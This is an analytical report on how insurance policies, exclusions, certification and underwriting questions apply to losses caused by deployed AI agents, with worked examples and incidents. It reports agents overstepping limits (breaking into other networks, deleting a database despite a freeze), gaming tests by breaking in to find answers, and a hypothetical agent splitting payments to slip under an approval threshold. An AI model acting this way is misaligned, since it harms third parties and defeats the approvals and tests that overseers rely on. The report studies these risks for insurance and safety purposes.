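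As of early December 2026, none of these insurers appears to have published an exclusion specific to AI agents. The closest wording is in the general AI exclusions. According to Big "I", a growing number of filings contain their own definitions of generative AI, and these definitions include "autonomous agents" along with language models and image generators.

An attack by an AI agent raises different problems for the victim and for the company whose agent carried it out. If another firm's agent breaks into the wholesaler's network, the wholesaler has suffered unauthorised access in the ordinary sense, and its claim should succeed unless its policy requires a human attacker or a criminal motive. An insurer that wrote such a requirement almost certainly didn't have agents in mind. In Merck's case, the New Jersey courts refused to extend an old exclusion to a new kind of attack. But they might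 not extend a grant of cover either, because the insured has to prove that its loss is covered.

The deployer of the attacking agent has a harder case. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *When AI goes off-script*, says the main issue is whether an agent's autonomous activity triggers the policy at all. The agent in its example broke in because that was the most efficient way to reach its assigned goal. Nobody had hacked the deployer, and nobody there had decided to attack anyone.

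The insurance broker Marsh has asked insurers not to adopt broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI merely changes an existing risk, it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by placing insurance, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. Studer's argument is still sound, because if an agent is involved in every payment a company makes, nearly every payment loss will involve AI.

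Doyle also said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". That may be consistent with a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. A professional may have hundreds of customers and could say yes because of a single loss, and many losses never become claims.

### Policies that don't mention AI

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents is in silent cover. They took the figure from Aon and didn't explain how anyone had measured it. Just before giving it, they quote a remark that insurers' portfolio managers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks" because they haven't asked and have no data. If that's right, it's hard to see how anyone could have calculated a percentage.

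The share of exposure that is silent also depends on how exposure is measured. Suppose 10,000 businesses have ordinary policies that don't mention AI, with $1 million limits, and each has a 0.1 percent yearly chance that an agent causes a full-limit loss. Another 500 businesses use agents heavily and have $1 million AI policies, and each has a 2 percent yearly chance of such a loss. Silent policies then account for 95 percent of the total limits but only half of the expected losses, which are $10 million a year for each group.

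Rosanes reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overstated, because Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, gains if businesses worry about their existing cover. Even so, most exposure is probably silent, since specialist AI policies are rare and expensive, and RAND's review of insurers' filings supports the same conclusion. The exact figure deserves little weight, and it describes the market in March, before many of the new exclusions could have reached customers at renewal.

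Professional liability insurance may be changing faster than other kinds. Research by Willis, also reported by Rosanes, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in that market moved from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions. Fenwick warns that narrower definitions or changes to the base form can also reduce cover without a conspicuous AI exclusion. A deployer could therefore have less cover than it had a year earlier even if its policy never mentions "artificial intelligence".

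Leung and colleagues give the most detailed account of which policies are silent on which risks. Three people independently coded each of 1,430 combinations of AI threat and insurance product as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They treated cyber, technology errors and omissions, directors' and officers', employment practices, crime and media policies as the older lines that might provide silent cover.

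The coders marked a combination as silent when the only evidence for a position was one press report, and they usually did the same when they disagreed. They also counted an exclusion form as excluding a threat whether or not insurers were attaching it to policies. The map is therefore more useful for finding wording that might cause a dispute than for estimating how much cover businesses have.

Leung and colleagues argue that silent AI is harder to resolve than silent cyber. In silent cyber disputes, the parties usually disagreed about whether an ordinary policy covered a loss that began with a cyberattack. With AI, they may also disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was a tool someone misused, was itself the faulty product, or just happened to be there. Each insurer has an incentive to choose an answer that makes another insurer pay.

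Lloyd's ordered in July 2019 that policies explicitly include or exclude cyber, starting with property damage and extending to all policies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. This would help deployers find out what their policies cover, but insurers could comply by excluding AI from every policy. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that exclusions would deprive insurers of claims that might teach them which safeguards work.

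### Whether an agent is a "user" or an "employee"

Many policies describe cover in terms of people. CSIS mentions the word "user", and the policy in the Mississippi law firm's case required an "employee" to have relied on the fraudulent email. Whether an agent counts as a "user" or "employee" can decide a claim, but a wider definition doesn't always help the insured. The clauses in this table are simplified.

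| Clause | If the word includes an agent | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Covers mistakes by a user | The agent's mistake is covered | It isn't, unless a person also made a mistake |
| Covers access by anyone except an authorised user | The agent's own actions aren't covered | They might be |
| Covers fraud that deceives an employee | Deceiving the agent is enough | A person must have been deceived |
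| Excludes dishonest acts by an employee | The insurer may try to use the exclusion | The exclusion doesn't apply |

"Employee" ordinarily means a person who works for someone. Courts will probably not extend the word to software, because the rule that favours the insured applies only to unclear wording. That hurts the wholesaler if a fake invoice deceives its AI agent, but also protects the wholesaler from an exclusion for dishonest employees.

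The meaning of "user" is more open to argument, because IT departments routinely give programs their own user accounts. Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent permission to edit supplier records and the agent deletes them all. The insurer could say the agent was an authorised user, so there was no unauthorised access. If the policy also covers mistakes by users, the wholesaler could agree and claim under that clause instead.

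The wholesaler could instead argue that the agent is a tool. The user would then be the employee who set it up, and the mistake would be giving it too much access. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better than treating software as staff. It might also lead an insurer to ask about agents' permissions in its next application form, which would be good for safety. But it doesn't help in the fake invoice case, because an employee who told the agent months ago to pay invoices didn't rely on that particular email.

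An insurer could settle most of this with a sentence defining "user". Until it does, a deployer can ask for that definition before buying the policy, although a small deployer may lack the bargaining power to get it.

### How courts might read the exclusions

No court has yet interpreted ISO's AI exclusions, but courts have long interpreted the phrase they use, "arising out of". Most American courts require only some causal connection, so the excluded thing need not be the main or immediate cause. Some read the phrase more narrowly in an exclusion than in a clause that grants coverage. "Arising out of" is a much looser causal test than the "solely as a result of" wording in Southwest's policy.

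Suppose a builder's agent drafts the design for a walkway and understates the load it has to carry. An engineer reviews and signs the drawing, and the walkway later collapses and injures people. If the builder's policy contains the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer has a strong case for denying the claim because the error began with the agent. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, also warns that insurers could deny claims for physical harm traceable to AI errors. The engineer's failure to catch the mistake was another cause, but it doesn't break the connection to the AI, so the review doesn't preserve the cover even though it made a collapse less likely.

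The exclusion applies only if the AI contributed to the harm. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage says it could apply to a contractor that used AI for a single estimate or design decision, if that work contributed to a later claim. But if a contractor used AI only to estimate the price of a walkway that later collapsed and injured people, and the price had nothing to do with the collapse, the injuries didn't arise out of AI under any sensible reading of the exclusion.

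The result is less certain when an agent is one of several independent causes. An agent might schedule a forklift's brake inspection a week late, and a driver might then speed through the warehouse and hit a visitor. If the driver was going too fast for good brakes to have helped, the late inspection made no difference and the exclusion shouldn't apply. If the accident would not have happened without both the speeding and the worn brakes, coverage varies by state. Some courts decide by the predominant cause, and others find coverage if an independent covered cause contributed.

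Insurers often prevent this dispute by excluding a loss "regardless of any other cause", but ISO's AI forms have no such wording. The same package includes a new assault and battery exclusion, which applies to any "actual, alleged or threatened" assault and to negligent supervision or monitoring of the person responsible. The AI forms mention neither allegations nor supervision (PropertyCasualty360 reprints both sets of wording). In CiCi, the judge noticed that HSB had drafted other endorsements more carefully. A deployer could similarly argue that its failure to supervise an agent is a separate, human cause that ISO knew how to exclude and didn't.

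That argument might work, but many judges would find "arising out of" broad enough without the extra words. It would work best for a deployer with poor supervision, since a careful one has no negligent supervision to point to, and an insurer that cared about safety would be unlikely to choose that result.

The lack of the word "alleged" matters most when someone sues. Suppose the injured visitor's lawyer writes that "an AI system" ran the warehouse, but the company has never used one. Courts in many states look only at the complaint and the policy to decide whether an insurer owes a defence. If the complaint blames only AI, the insurer might cite CG 40 47 to refuse a defence, even though the allegation is false. If it also blames the driver, the insurer will usually have to defend the whole suit, because part of it could be covered.

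Berkley's exclusion gives the insurer a better argument, since it applies to "alleged" use. The insured could then lose its defence cover, and perhaps its cover for a settlement, because of a false allegation. An injured person who wants to be paid from the insurance therefore has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint and blame human error, which the insured company would also prefer.

Broad AI exclusions can also give deployers a reason not to keep logs, even though logs would help them find an agent's errors and prevent new ones. Because the insurer has to prove that AI contributed to the loss, a deployer with such an exclusion and no logs may be more likely to get paid than one that recorded everything its agent did. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they can less easily penalise it for never having created any.

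Some deployers may lose cover because of AI they adopted to make work safer. A white paper by Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, described in Rosanes, gives the example of companies that use AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the software identifies the wrong cause and a worker is later injured, an insurer could invoke the CG 40 47 exclusion. The risk is speculative, and Haven sells this kind of software, but the exclusion has no exception for an AI tool that prevents far more injuries than it causes.

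### No decided case yet

No court appears to have decided a lawsuit over one of the new AI exclusions, or over whether an older policy covers a loss caused by a deployed agent. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no bellwether case. Lyons, writing for a December issue, also describes such disputes as still to come.

Lawsuits about AI itself are common, and a Gallagher study found that they rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. Patent, copyright and privacy claims were among the largest groups, and few of those resemble a claim over an agent that pays the wrong supplier. Suits like these can lead to coverage disputes when the defendant asks its insurer to pay. McMullin expects the first coverage disputes to arise under errors and omissions and directors' and officers' policies, where insurers may apply AI exclusions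 most aggressively. If so, courts would consider Berkley's wording before ISO's.

A court ruling could take years. The Mississippi law firm got one less than two years after its loss, while Merck waited about four and a half years for its first. At that pace, a court would rule on a mid-2026 loss between spring 2028 and the end of 2030. Most business policies renew every year, so by then the insurer could have changed the disputed wording several times.

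## Insurance sold for AI agents and the safeguards it asks for

A deployer unwilling to wait for those rulings can buy a policy that explicitly covers AI. CSIS calls such policies "boutique" because even the largest published limits are only $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is probably still plenty for a wholesaler with one payments agent. The conditions for a payout are a bigger concern for such a business.

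### What makes each policy pay

Munich Re has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for a particular AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one version that lets AI vendors back a performance guarantee and another that covers a business's own losses from AI it built or bought. Before selling a policy, Munich Re examines how the customer developed the model and uses past results to estimate the chance of underperformance. The insurer Mosaic sells vendors a version with up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to other policies.

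Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, started in 2025 with a similar trigger. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, one mistake wouldn't trigger a payment, but a chatbot's fall from 95 percent correct answers to 85 percent could. In January, Armilla (2026) announced a broader "all risks" policy with limits of up to $25 million. It lists failures by agents, including "incorrect decisions, improper tool use, or escalation errors". But the announcement mostly describes claims by other people and investigations by regulators. The policy might cover a lawsuit by the wholesaler's underpaid supplier, but it's less clear that it would replace the money the wholesaler overpaid and can't recover.

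Testudo's product has a litigation trigger, according to CSIS, so the wholesaler would have to be sued before the policy paid. The website AgentInsured lists the limit as $9.25 million, but this figure needs better confirmation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Cristian Trout, offers up to $50 million in coverage. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification together. Its certification standard is AIUC-1.

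Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sell. CFC (2026) announced in June that it was adding explicit AI wording to seven products, including cyber and technology errors and omissions, and that it would address invented output and model drift (a gradual decline in a model's performance). This helps customers by preventing disputes over whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers it. The announcement includes no requirement for new safeguards, so the change may do little for safety.

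AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy, the *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, is much narrower. It lists three risks for businesses building their own generative AI: poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, and violations of new rules such as the EU's AI Act. It does not cover ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. Most deployers rent someone else's model, and CSIS suggests such models are left out because an insurer can check training data and testing only when the customer controls the model.

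| Product | Pays when | Published limit | Main gap for a payments agent | Checks before cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Measured performance falls below an agreed level | 15 million through Mosaic | Mistakes within the agreed level | Development process and past results, which affect the premium |
| Armilla | Mostly when a third party claims or a regulator investigates | $25 million | The deployer's own losses | Evaluation and certification of the system |
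| Testudo | Someone sues over generative AI | $9.25 million, weakly sourced | The deployer's own losses | – |
| AIUC | – | $50 million | – | Audit and technical tests under AIUC-1 |
| CFC | The ordinary policy's trigger occurs | Presumably the ordinary policy's | Depends on the policy | – |
| AXA XL | One of three named risks occurs | – | Ordinary agent mistakes and rented AI | – |

A dash means that the sellers' announcements and CSIS's comparison don't give the detail.

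Insurance policies written for AI can still exclude many AI-related losses. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now, because such failures could lead to many claims at once. A deployer with this exclusion could lose coverage if investigators attributed a loss to the model rather than to the deployer's own set-up.

### What applicants have to state

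Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an underwriter needs to know how much authority a company has given its AI system, which actions need approval, and which outside systems the agent can change. Hearing only that the company uses AI tells the underwriter little, because the same model may be a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much larger one when it controls payments.

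Some of this is measurable. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities) in July 2026, lists the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions and the time needed to detect and reverse an error. Suppose software limits the wholesaler's agent to paying out $100,000 a day. The agent can misdirect at most $200,000 if staff would notice a fault within two days, but up to $3 million if they would take six weeks, or 30 working days.

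Insurers don't yet seem to have a common application form for agents, and Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write one. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. An adviser quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* says colleagues look at whether a company has AI usage policies, access controls and staff training. These questions resemble the old cyber insurance questions about whether a business has a written security policy. The table gives illustrative questions for agents, with evidence that would be more informative to an insurer than a "yes" answer.

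| Subject | Question that is easy to answer "yes" | More useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Is human approval required for high-risk actions? | A list of everything the agent can do without approval |
| Permissions | Does the agent have only the access it needs? | Its actual permissions and payment caps |
| Logging | Do you log the agent's activity? | A reconstruction of one past payment from the logs |
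| Testing | Did you test the agent before using it? | The test cases, error rate and model version |
| Updates | Do you review changes to the agent? | The date of the last change and of the last test |

AIUC-1 addresses all five subjects. It lists restricting an agent to approved tools, capping its transactions and tracking its tool calls as things a company should do, and human approval for sensitive operations as something it may do. So an agent could apparently earn the certificate without anyone approving its payments. There is a decent case for this choice, because a tester can confirm in minutes that software blocks a payment above the cap but needs much longer to find out whether a person is really checking.

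### "Is human approval required for high-risk actions?"

Nearly every business can now truthfully say it has multi-factor authentication, so insurers no longer learn much from asking. The question about human approval could become just as uninformative.

The approval step may cover only some of the dangerous actions. LatticeFlow offers a test that scores an agent from 0 to 1 by the share of its high-risk actions that have an approval step in its design. Suppose the wholesaler lists four such actions: making large payments, changing bank details, adding suppliers and issuing refunds. If only the first two need approval, the score is 0.5, but whoever fills in the form could still answer "yes". The score counts only actions that the operator calls high-risk, so the wholesaler could raise it to 1 by deleting the last two from its list, without making the agent safer.

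The form may not define "high-risk" either. A wholesaler might reasonably set the threshold at $10,000 per payment. Its agent could then lose $500,000 through 625 overpayments of $800 each without needing approval.

The term "approval" is just as vague. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", so reviewers may check less carefully if an insurer requires more approvals. AWS recommends reserving review for decisions where human judgment changes the outcome, and logging who approved each one and when.

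An update can also defeat an approval rule that nobody has changed. Suppose the wholesaler's answer is complete and accurate in January, and the vendor switches to a new model in March. Because invoices above $10,000 wait for approval, the new model pays them in instalments of $9,000. The wholesaler's answer is still literally true, since the rule is still in place.

AIUC-1 calls for companies to define which changes need formal approval, including the choice of model. For other changes, it gives a 10 percent shift in test performance as an example of one that matters. That could be a poor threshold for a payments agent, because a drop in accuracy from 99.5 to 98.5 percent changes the score by about 1 percent but triples the error rate.

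After a large loss, an insurer could re-examine any of these answers, as Travelers did with ICS's, and the same rules about false statements and continuing promises would apply to the wholesaler.

### Whether insurers can check agents better than networks

Agents can leave better evidence than most office work, because software can log their actions, permissions and approvals. AIUC recommends relying on these records instead of the model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match what it did. Under the AIUC-1 standard, companies should keep basic activity logs, but recording approvals and making logs tamper-evident are optional. So a certified deployer that promised human approval might lack the record that would prove it kept that promise.

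An insurer can also repeat a test thousands of times. If an agent has the same chance p of getting each invoice wrong, its chance of getting n invoices right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a rough upper limit for the error rate after a perfect test:

p ≈ 3/n

After an agent handles 3,000 invoices without a mistake, the insurer can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. At that rate, an agent handling 50,000 invoices a year would make at most about 50 mistakes. A cyber insurer can hire people to attack a customer's network, but it can't use the result to predict how often criminals will get in next year.

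The calculation assumes that next year's invoices resemble the test invoices. A supplier's new layout would break that assumption, which is how the wholesaler's losses began. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring outside tests of an agent's tool calls at least every three months. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, says auditors also review the agent's production code, settings and logs.

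Continuous monitoring would catch more. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers work with model providers to track customers' AI usage and monitor their safeguards. Coalition already scans its cyber customers from outside, but an insurer watching an agent's actions would learn much more about the business. Customers may refuse, particularly if their lawyers expect the insurer to use the data to dispute a claim.

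The strongest objection is that agents change quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which would mean eightfold growth during a one-year policy. That rate applies to the best available models, and a deployer can often keep its payments agent on an older one. But a business that always takes the latest version may be running an agent its insurer has never tested.

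Insurers also depend on vendors for much of what they know about AI agents. The latest AI Agent Index, a survey of agents and what their developers disclose, found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. CSIS reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion about the most advanced models. Developers restrict access to some of them, and many models now score so highly on public tests that the results are of little use to insurers, who have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

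Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, where they believed the answers were stored. They evidently treated the task as a test and tried to score well. An agent that can tell test invoices from real ones might handle the test ones more carefully, so 3,000 correct answers would be weak evidence of how well it does its ordinary work. AIUC-1's published controls don't address this.

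An insurer could mix test invoices into the agent's live work, or have people recheck a random sample of real payments and compare the error rate with the one found in testing. These checks matter more for an agent that pursues the wrong goal than for one that misreads a currency column by mistake, since simple mistakes should appear in both testing and live work.

How well an insurer can assess an AI agent depends on the agent's job. An insurer could probably assess an agent that reads invoices better than it has ever assessed a customer's network. But if an agent can write code, browse the web and contact strangers, tests cover only a small part of what it might do, so the insurer largely has to rely on asking about safeguards, as it does with networks.

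### An agreed target or a promise of controls

A performance trigger avoids many of the disputes described so far. If the policy promises payment when accuracy falls below 98 percent, nobody has to decide whether the vendor's model or the deployer's set-up was at fault. The insurer also has no reason to check whether staff skipped an approval step described in the application, unless another policy term makes that relevant.

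This clarity comes with narrower cover. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 4,000 invoices a month and normally gets 99 percent right, with most of its 40 mistakes trivial. One month, a supplier changes its layout and the agent overpays another 25 invoices by $20,000 each. The wholesaler loses $500,000, but a policy with a 98 percent accuracy target pays nothing because accuracy has fallen only to about 98.4 percent.

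Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events", but this loss is rare and large. The wholesaler could ask for a target based on money instead of invoices. For example, the insurer could pay when the agent sends more than 1 percent of the money it handles to the wrong place. That would fit the risk better, though the insurer would presumably charge more.

Measuring performance can also cause disputes. Somebody has to decide which payments were wrong, and the insured often holds the data. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that uses AI to value homes, where Munich Re pays for a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". Valuers often disagree, so lawyers could argue at length about what a human valuer would have done. Mosaic's version may also bring back disputes over fault,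 if a claim depends on whether the AI performed badly or the customer deployed it negligently.

The effect on safety is mixed. The agreed target works like a retention, since the deployer bears the losses below it. Above the target, the deployer has less reason to switch off an agent as it gets worse. Requiring the deployer to stop the agent at a set error rate would fix this, but the policy would then contain a promise of controls after all.

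A policy that covers agent mistakes but requires a promised approval step could pay the whole $500,000 if staff had reviewed the payments and missed the error. If they had skipped the review, the wholesaler might get nothing. A deployer with reliable staff and good logs should prefer this policy, but one that isn't sure its staff do the reviews might be better off with the policy based on a measured target, even though it covers less.

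### Who certifies the certifiers

An insurer that can't test every agent itself may rely on a certificate. For AIUC-1 certification, outside firms such as Schellman collect audit evidence, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has both the certificate and insurance, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

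In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out several conflicts of interest. Vendors pick their own auditors, who want repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which part of its product to submit. A deployer could therefore buy a certified agent and then use it with tools and data that nobody tested. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular deployment is safe.

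AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a real incentive that ordinary auditors don't have. Its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays rather than its insurance partners, and it applies only to certified agents that AIUC insures.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) makes a similar objection to proposals for government-licensed private certifiers of the most advanced AI systems. He compares them to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which competed to please the companies whose securities they rated. California's SB 813, which failed, would also have given certified developers protection from lawsuits. Weil argues that this protection would encourage companies to do only what the certificate requires. He would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers choose the testers, since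 an insurer that accepts a lenient test has to pay the resulting claims. CSIS, by contrast, wants governments to license independent verifiers so that insurers get the information they lack.

Weil is one of Trout's co-authors, and the cyber record is awkward for their position because many cyber insurers settled for shallow questionnaires even though they too had their own money at stake. Weil concedes that it isn't enough for the insurer to bear the risk, and also wants the insured to share the costs and the insurer to hold adequate capital.

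Weil's account of Underwriters Laboratories gives some support to paid certification in the wholesaler's case. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, but manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so they want honest tests. A wholesaler that buys a payments agent likewise bears most of the cost when the agent fails, so it has good reason to prefer a strict certificate, if it can tell which ones are strict.

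Smaller remedies might also help. Trout and colleagues suggest that industry bodies accredit auditors, which would take one job away from AIUC. An insurer could also choose and pay the tester for each application. AIUC wants assessors to disclose their scope, methods and conflicts of interest, and warns that relying on a few testers could create "correlated false confidence". If every insurer accepts the same test, an error in it will affect all their customers at once.

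### What safer deployers save

Claims that AI insurance rewards safe deployment are so far mostly advertising or proposals. Munich Re makes the clearest link between safety and price of any of these sellers, stating that "the quality of the model and its performance stability determine the premium", but it doesn't publish its rates. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores and safeguards to set prices, which suggests that many don't yet. None of the sellers appears to have published a discount for human approval or a comparison of premiums for agents with better and worse results.

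The discounts could be larger than in cyber insurance. Suppose tests show that one agent will make about 50 mistakes a year and another about 150, and that each mistake costs $400. Expected losses are $20,000 and $60,000, so an insurer covering all of them could charge the safer agent's deployer $40,000 less. That discount would pay for the $40,000 approval step in the earlier example.

However, a business has little reason to insure losses this predictable, because its premiums would roughly equal the cost of the mistakes plus the insurer's expenses. Vendors have a better reason to buy, because an insured guarantee reassures their customers, and Munich Re promises shorter sales cycles in its sales material. Zeltser likewise thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 is that buyers ask for it. Safeguards for agents may therefore spread the way multi-factor authentication did,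 as a condition of doing business rather than for a discount.

Until sellers publish their prices, a deployer can ask for two quotes, one for the agent with an approval step and one for the agent without it. The deployer should also ask whether the cheaper policy makes the approval step a warranty.

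## Who would pay when a deployed agent causes a loss

When a deployed agent causes a loss, the deployer can claim on its insurance and try to recover money from the vendor. It bears whatever the insurer and vendor don't pay. Nobody seems to have published an account of an insurance claim over a deployed agent, so three well-known incidents serve as test claims here.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

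In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

An English court would probably agree. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes English law for new technology. According to the statement, a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be liable for careless false statements. Slaughter and May reports that the taskforce suggests judging carelessness by decisions about design, testing and deployment, not by the false answer itself. That approach would help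 a deployer with good test records. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it could hardly have shown that it had been careful.

Errors and omissions cover is the natural policy for such a claim, because a customer lost money by relying on a faulty service. But $650 is far below any plausible retention, so insurance would matter only if the chatbot had misled many passengers. The insurer and the airline would then probably dispute how to count the passengers' claims.

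Suppose 5,000 passengers each won $650, for a total of $3.25 million, and the airline had a $100,000 retention for each claim. If the policy treats all 5,000 as one claim because they came from the same error, the insurer pays $3.15 million. If it treats them as separate claims, each one is smaller than the retention and the insurer pays nothing. Agents repeat their mistakes, so a deployer should read the clause on related claims as carefully as the exclusions.

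The insurer might also argue that the airline had only refunded part of its fares, since many errors and omissions policies exclude refunds of the insured's own charges. Air Canada would have a good answer, because its real policy didn't allow late applications and it would have owed Moffatt nothing without the chatbot's mistake.

### A coding agent and a deleted database

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems.

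The lasting loss was small. Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company article reproduced in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin mostly lost time, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund.

If the data had been unrecoverable, Lemkin might have claimed under a cyber policy that pays to recreate lost records. The insurer could have replied that the agent was an authorised user of the database, and Lemkin could have argued that the freeze withdrew that authorisation. Lemkin's argument is decent, but the freeze was evidently an instruction, not a technical barrier, and a policy written with outside attackers in mind may not cover an insider that disobeys. A policy that covers accidental deletion would avoid the question of authorisation.

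The two sides could also have disagreed about the amount. The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a feature that could undo database changes, and NDTV reports Masad's statement that customers could restore a backup with one click. Backups help the insured whatever the policy says about them, but an insurer wouldn't want to pay someone to rebuild records that the customer could quickly restore.

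If Lemkin had sued, Replit would have turned to its technology errors and omissions policy. Masad wrote publicly that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Many liability policies forbid the insured to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. This hardly matters for one refund, but a vendor that apologised the same way to thousands of customers could give its insurer a reason to contest the claim.

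Replit also began separating customers' development databases from their live ones that weekend. This was probably the most useful safeguard available, and the company seems to have added it because of bad publicity, without prompting from an insurer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers. This happened during a developer's own test, not a customer's deployment. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Hugging Face's initial findings showed no changes to public models or users' datasets.

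Hugging Face would have had to investigate the break-in and replace the credentials, which are ordinary costs under a cyber policy. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, reports that neither company has disclosed a claim and that most current policy wordings require a human attacker, or malicious code deployed by one. He doesn't quote any of these wordings, and many cyber policies refer simply to unauthorised access, which would describe this break-in.

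If Hugging Face's policy requires malice, its own staff's statements have made the claim harder to win. An employee who helped write its technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), and its chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. Hugging Face could reply that breaking into another company's computers is malicious whatever the purpose, just as someone who breaks into a building only to read a document is still a burglar.

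OpenAI might claim under a cyber or technology errors and omissions policy if Hugging Face sought compensation. Clyde & Co (*When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems. Rosanes thinks liability policies fit the incident badly because they assume a human decision or failure. That problem looks smaller than he suggests, because people at OpenAI decided to run the test and chose how to supervise it, and anyone suing would call those decisions negligent.

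An exclusion for deliberate or criminal acts would probably cause more trouble. To use it, OpenAI's insurer would have to treat the agents' purpose as the company's own. The UK taskforce says nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's acts, the way an employer is for an employee's, because the system isn't a legal person. A court that accepted this would probably also hesitate to attribute an agent's intentions to its operator.

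OpenAI also paused training of its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems. An insurer would call the pause voluntary and not a covered interruption, although the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the costs Southwest chose to incur after its outage.

A deployer whose agent broke into another company's systems would have the same arguments with its insurers. It would also have to decide whether to seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent.

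### What vendors agree to pay

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that under many technology agreements the customer ultimately bears the risk of an agent's actions. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is", without promising that it is accurate, reliable or fit for the customer's purpose.

Many vendors also cap their liability. Bristows' *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025), a law firm's review of AI providers' terms, found three that capped liability at twelve months' fees and one that capped it at €10,000. Under a twelve-month cap, a business that pays $1,000 a month for an agent could recover at most $12,000 from the vendor, whether the agent drafts emails or pays suppliers. This kind of cap depends on the price of the service, which may have little to do with how much damage the agent can do.

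Claims over intellectual property are the main exception. Bristows found that five of the ten providers promised to protect customers against copyright claims over the AI's output. In its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to cover business customers' liability for claims that the output infringes intellectual property. The promise has conditions, and it doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known of the problem.

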